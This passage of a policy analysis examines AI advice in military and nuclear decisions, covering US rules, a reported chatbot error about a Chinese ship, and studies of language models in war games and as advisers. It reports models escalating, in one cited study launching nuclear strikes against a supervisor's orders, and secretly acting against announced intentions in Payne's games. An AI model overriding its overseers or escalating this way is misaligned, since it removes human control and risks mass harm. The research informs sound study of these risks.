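Allies use similar phrases. The British armed forces refer to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility, according to The Cove. None of these phrases settles whether a machine may name the target and the action if a person remains responsible.

The directive also covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that finds targets and recommends strikes but launches nothing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software linking detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system. A weapon's classification can also depend on the rules for its use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require a person to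 take part.

These definitions may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in July.

Congress is considering rules in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate committee's draft for the 2027 financial year, which would require the armed forces to record the data and logic behind target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses. With such records, an investigator could trace wrong advice to its source.

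The House draft, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, instead asks for procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. Naming someone in advance means that not everyone can deny responsibility afterwards. But if that person has only seconds and a single screen, it may also decide in advance who will be blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. The Senate's record of the machine's logic would at least give her evidence to cite in her defence.

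The Senate draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" from its reviews and its general requirement for human judgement. The exemption does not extend to a separate clause that bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement.

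The FDA requires more outside review of medical software when there is less time to decide, whereas the senators' bill would require less for defensive weapons. The bill's exemption makes sense at the moment of firing, when a delay could kill the crew, but it is harder to justify for reviews done years before the weapon is fielded. Both Patriot accidents in 2003 involved the kind of urgent defence that the bill would exempt, and a peacetime review could have caught the overly broad criteria for identifying missiles.

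### Does "human control" limit machine advice?

After a nuclear war, few people might be left to hold an inquiry, so rules have to work beforehand. In the best-known commitment, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, welcomes the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* but calls it nonbinding. He worries more about AI that gives leaders false confidence in their information than about AI that launches missiles.

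An earlier American promise went further. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice that reach the president. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* notes that the sentence appeared in a paragraph on how nuclear weapons might be used by accident.

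That word has proved hard to keep. Shanahan notes that an early draft of a US declaration on military AI used almost the same phrase, but that the published version did not mention nuclear weapons. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's nuclear decisions, but it has no equivalent for informing those decisions. It also identifies opportunities for AI to make early warning networks more secure. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning.

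The 2026 defense authorization act seems to have added no rule on AI in nuclear decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists none, and neither does the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. Both cover only selected provisions, so they could have left out a minor one.

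The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which would be stronger than a statement of policy. But the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made a week earlier, to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. The draft is not yet law, and the final act may differ.

A hypothetical case helps show how much these texts restrict. During an alert, a program joins the president's conference call, reads the sensors and puts the chance of an attack at 96 percent. It recommends that the president order the second of the handbook's three options within four minutes. The president agrees, and officers carry out the order.

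| Commitment | What it covers | Would it rule out this advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Not if a person takes part in preparing it |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| NDAA for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | No |
| Senate draft for 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Probably not, because the president still decides |

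A promise of human control therefore barely limits what a machine may advise. It does rule out a system that launches by default if nobody responds, which would be the most dangerous design. Governments can easily make this promise because it doesn't require them to give up any tool they want. General Anthony Cotton, when he led US Strategic Command, promised both to keep a human in the loop and to use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, likewise warns against reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate.

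One argument for leaving advice unregulated is that better analysis might expose a false alarm. Another is that a ban on "advice" would be hard to define, since a report of a 96 percent chance of attack already pushes a president towards one answer. Still, some limits would be easy to write. A rule could forbid software from naming a nuclear response during an alert but let it report what the sensors show. Gillibrand's ban would also have applied before an alert, to how options get into the handbook.

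Shanahan proposes that anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear planning should have to declare it, and that leaders should know what part AI played in the recommendations they receive. Disclosure would be most useful before a crisis, because the officers who prepare briefings could check the sources months ahead. A president with ten minutes to decide could do little with the news that a language model had drafted part of the briefing.

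## How machine advice affects escalation between states

In a crisis between nuclear powers, each government treats the other's response as evidence. If bombers take off because of a false alarm, their commander can recall them, but the other side may already have seen them.

Machine advice could push a fast-moving crisis between states towards war if leaders act on weaker evidence or spend less time checking it, or if each side fears that the other will let its machines decide. An opponent could also feed the software false signals. But the same software might detect threats earlier, raise fewer false alarms or recommend waiting. Researchers have studied how language models behave in simulated crises much more than how real governments use the models' advice.

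### A false report about a Chinese ship

One real case became public in September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

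According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". Military aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

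As far as anyone has reported, the chatbot described a cargo and did not recommend boarding the ship. A ban on machine recommendations would therefore not have prevented the mistake. Officials caught it by checking the source, which they would have less time to do with a missile than with a slow ship.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, and that leaders are very unlikely to ask an AI about a strike or let a machine decide. That may be true, but in this case the chatbot's mistake sent aircraft towards a Chinese ship without any leader having to consult the chatbot. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, that AI can contribute to a nuclear war without recommending a strike,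 by shaping the information that reaches leaders.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, is also concerned about AI outside nuclear forces. Its *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) points out that nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. A country that lost such a satellite in a conventional war might think its opponent was preparing a nuclear strike.

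### Does faster advice mean less checking?

AI has already greatly sped up some military decisions. The US military's Maven Smart System helps identify targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), it reportedly gave senior commanders in the war with Iran information within minutes that used to take hours or days. Earlier, an Army unit of about twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000.

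SIPRI warns that AI advisors may push leaders to react faster and make more mistakes. But faster analysis can also leave more time for checking. If software cuts the analysis of a warning from six minutes to one, a president with twelve minutes has five more minutes to wait for radar. That gain disappears if commanders start to expect an answer five minutes sooner, or if the other side uses its own faster software to attack sooner. The speed of the Iran campaign shows that AI can save time, but not how much of that time commanders spent on checking.

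### A list of options can change the choice

SIPRI also argues that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting. Benk and Miller found that recommendations lowered people's thresholds, which gives this some support, but the people they studied were solving word puzzles.

Slovic and Lin describe an experiment that is closer to the subject, although it did not involve AI. Researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Researchers gave some participants the option of a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and gave others the option of one that would kill 2 million. Later, everyone saw both strikes side by side.

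| Nuclear options shown | Chose the strike killing 100,000 | Chose the strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Both | About 35% | 5.1% |

When people saw only one strike, a death toll twenty times higher barely reduced support for it. Slovic and Lin attribute this to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. When people saw both strikes, they rejected the larger one, but support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent, perhaps because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

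Software that only drafts a list of options could influence a president in the same way, even if every number on the list were correct and nobody recommended anything. The effect might be smaller, because presidents have advisers and far more at stake than survey participants.

### Language models playing leaders

In most crisis simulations with language models, the model makes the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run invented nations for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. They tended to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

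Those models are now very old, but later ones have behaved similarly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models. In its simulations, better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions, including launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer contests between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two rival nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

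| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through such a replacement, though it had already chosen extreme actions, a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

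The game offered eight ways to give ground or surrender, and no model used any of them, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. These deadlines limited the number of turns, not the seconds the model had to think, so GPT-5.2 was like a leader who expects to lose everything by waiting, rather than one who has no time to read the screen. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

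In Payne's games, the models played leaders rather than advising them. Every game had a winner, and no person could refuse a model's choice. The results are a reason not to let models make the decision, and several governments have promised not to. They are weaker evidence about advice, because a model that bluffs well when playing a leader might still brief a president carefully.

### Language models giving advice

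In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, recommended responses to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams with the same task. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let a new AI weapon select targets. More worryingly, it made no significant difference whether the instructions described the people being simulated as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A model with that weakness would be a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader might react.

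In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend actions to real countries in 151 invented situations. In the 76 situations that concerned escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a new order each time.

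The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended using a nuclear weapon in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

When asked each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time on only 43 percent of the questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, a leader who asks once has a 40 percent chance of getting that advice and does not see the other answers. Staff could run the question many times and show the leader how often each answer came up.

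Consistency did not guarantee restraint, however. Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, recommended both no escalation (58 percent) and nuclear use (1.9 percent) more often than any other model.

The recommendations also depended on which country the model advised. Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear recommendations was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some threaten early use. Wording had a smaller effect. Adding two sentences, which said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models.

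Nobody knows whether 8 or 23 percent is high, because no human experts answered the same questions. The models also could not recommend gathering more information, which is often the best advice after an ambiguous warning. Companies have since released newer models than those Jensen and colleagues or Payne tested, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### How future officers use advice

Bad advice causes escalation only if somebody follows it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

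The cadets were compared with 702 adults from an earlier experiment with the same task, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) reported that experiment, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, and found that people who knew a little about AI were especially likely to trust it too much.

When the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3 percent of cadets switched to its answer, compared with 18.2 percent of the other young adults. These estimates are for the easier aircraft and adjust for differences in age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested than when told that testing was still under way (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). The other adults changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

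Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think military training may explain the cadets' better results. But the cadets also took part three years later than the other participants and were much better at the task in practice.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust because it seems to include trials in which people kept an answer that was already right. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they would have received AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them.

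The cadets' task of identifying aircraft is closer to an air defence crew's work than to a president's. The cadets also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which tends to protect people from wrong advice. None of these studies showed an AI's recommendation to experienced leaders during a simulated crisis and measured whether those leaders escalated.

### Expecting the other side's machine to act

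A government may react to its opponent's machines as well as its own. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on countries that came to its aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

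People doubt an ordinary nuclear threat because carrying it out would invite a devastating reply. A machine that launches automatically removes the chance that a leader will change their mind. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that this could tempt governments to build such machines.

The same reasoning might apply, more weakly, to machine advice. A government that believes its opponent's generals do whatever their software recommends may become more cautious about provoking them, or it may strike before the software can recommend anything. The British experiment supports the cautious reaction, but its participants faced a threat to punish them for intervening, not a sign that an attack was about to begin. In Payne's simulations, where the players were language models, threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

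### False signals from an opponent

An opponent could deceive the AI advisor. SIPRI notes that machine-learning systems are particularly vulnerable to attacks that make them misjudge threats. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the related dangers of an enemy using AI to break into nuclear command systems or to feed leaders disinformation.

A nuclear power has little reason to fake an attack on a rival, since the rival might retaliate. It has more reason to hide a real attack, or to cause so many false alarms that crews stop responding. A third country or a terrorist group might want to make two rivals fight. These are arguments about motive, and none of the sources describes a government that has deceived an enemy's nuclear warning software.

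An attack on the software could be dangerous even if the false signal deceived no one. In an example from SIPRI, an AI-assisted cyberattack hits a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons, and the victim might treat it as an attack on its nuclear forces. As with accidental errors, the best protection against false data is a separate sensor, provided the attacker has not compromised that too.

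### How AI could calm a crisis

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) accepts that AI can improve strategic warning but raises concerns about new vulnerabilities. Agahi expects AI to help crews reject false alarms, but cautions that the software may lack the political and military context needed to judge what a launch means.

Earlier detection gives leaders more time, but early evidence is often ambiguous. Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as a possible sign of preparations. Without the AI, the official might have learned of the movement later, or never.

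Fewer false alarms should make war less likely, provided people don't react more strongly to those that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 false alarms a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a launch. The yearly risk is about 1 percent. Software that eliminates 80 of them reduces the risk to 0.2 percent. But if officers come to trust the other 20 so much that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a launch, the risk is back at about 1 percent.

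A machine could also recommend waiting. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested often recommended no escalation, but nobody has yet shown that frightened leaders would follow such advice.

### One launch, two messages

In this invented crisis, Country A and Country B are nuclear-armed rivals. B launches a satellite without telling A, and A's satellites detect the rocket's heat. A's radar will need four minutes to show where the rocket is going. The table shows what might happen after each of two possible messages from A's software.

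| Minute | "Probable launch, moderate confidence" | "Prepare to respond" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's officers ask for radar data and telephone B | A's officers order mobile missile launchers out of their shelters |
| 4 | Radar shows the rocket flying away from A, and the officers end the alarm | Radar shows the same, and A cancels the order, but some launchers are already on the road |
| 6 | B has seen nothing unusual | B's satellites detect A's launchers, and B's software also advises its officers to prepare |
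| 8 | | B moves its own launchers |
| 10 | | A's software detects B's launchers and raises its estimate of an attack |

By minute 10, A is treating a reaction to its own mistake as new evidence against B. No sensor has failed, and both governments have taken only defensive steps. A telephone call could still end the crisis if each side believed the other.

The wording doesn't guarantee either outcome. Under standing orders like those of the American bomber command in 1980, A could send out its launchers after the left-hand message too. A recommendation to "wait three minutes for radar" would lead to the calmer outcome. But if the attack were real, A might lose some of its launchers by waiting, which is why its generals might want software that advises them to prepare.

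B's reaction depends on how unusual it thinks the movement is. Suppose B initially estimates a 2 percent chance that A is about to attack, and expects launchers to move in 90 percent of real preparations and 5 percent of other crises. Seeing launchers move then raises B's estimate to about 27 percent. But if A's new software triggers enough extra precautions that launchers move in 30 percent of other crises, the correct estimate is only about 6 percent. B could work that out only if it knew how A's software behaves, and A has military reasons to keep that secret.
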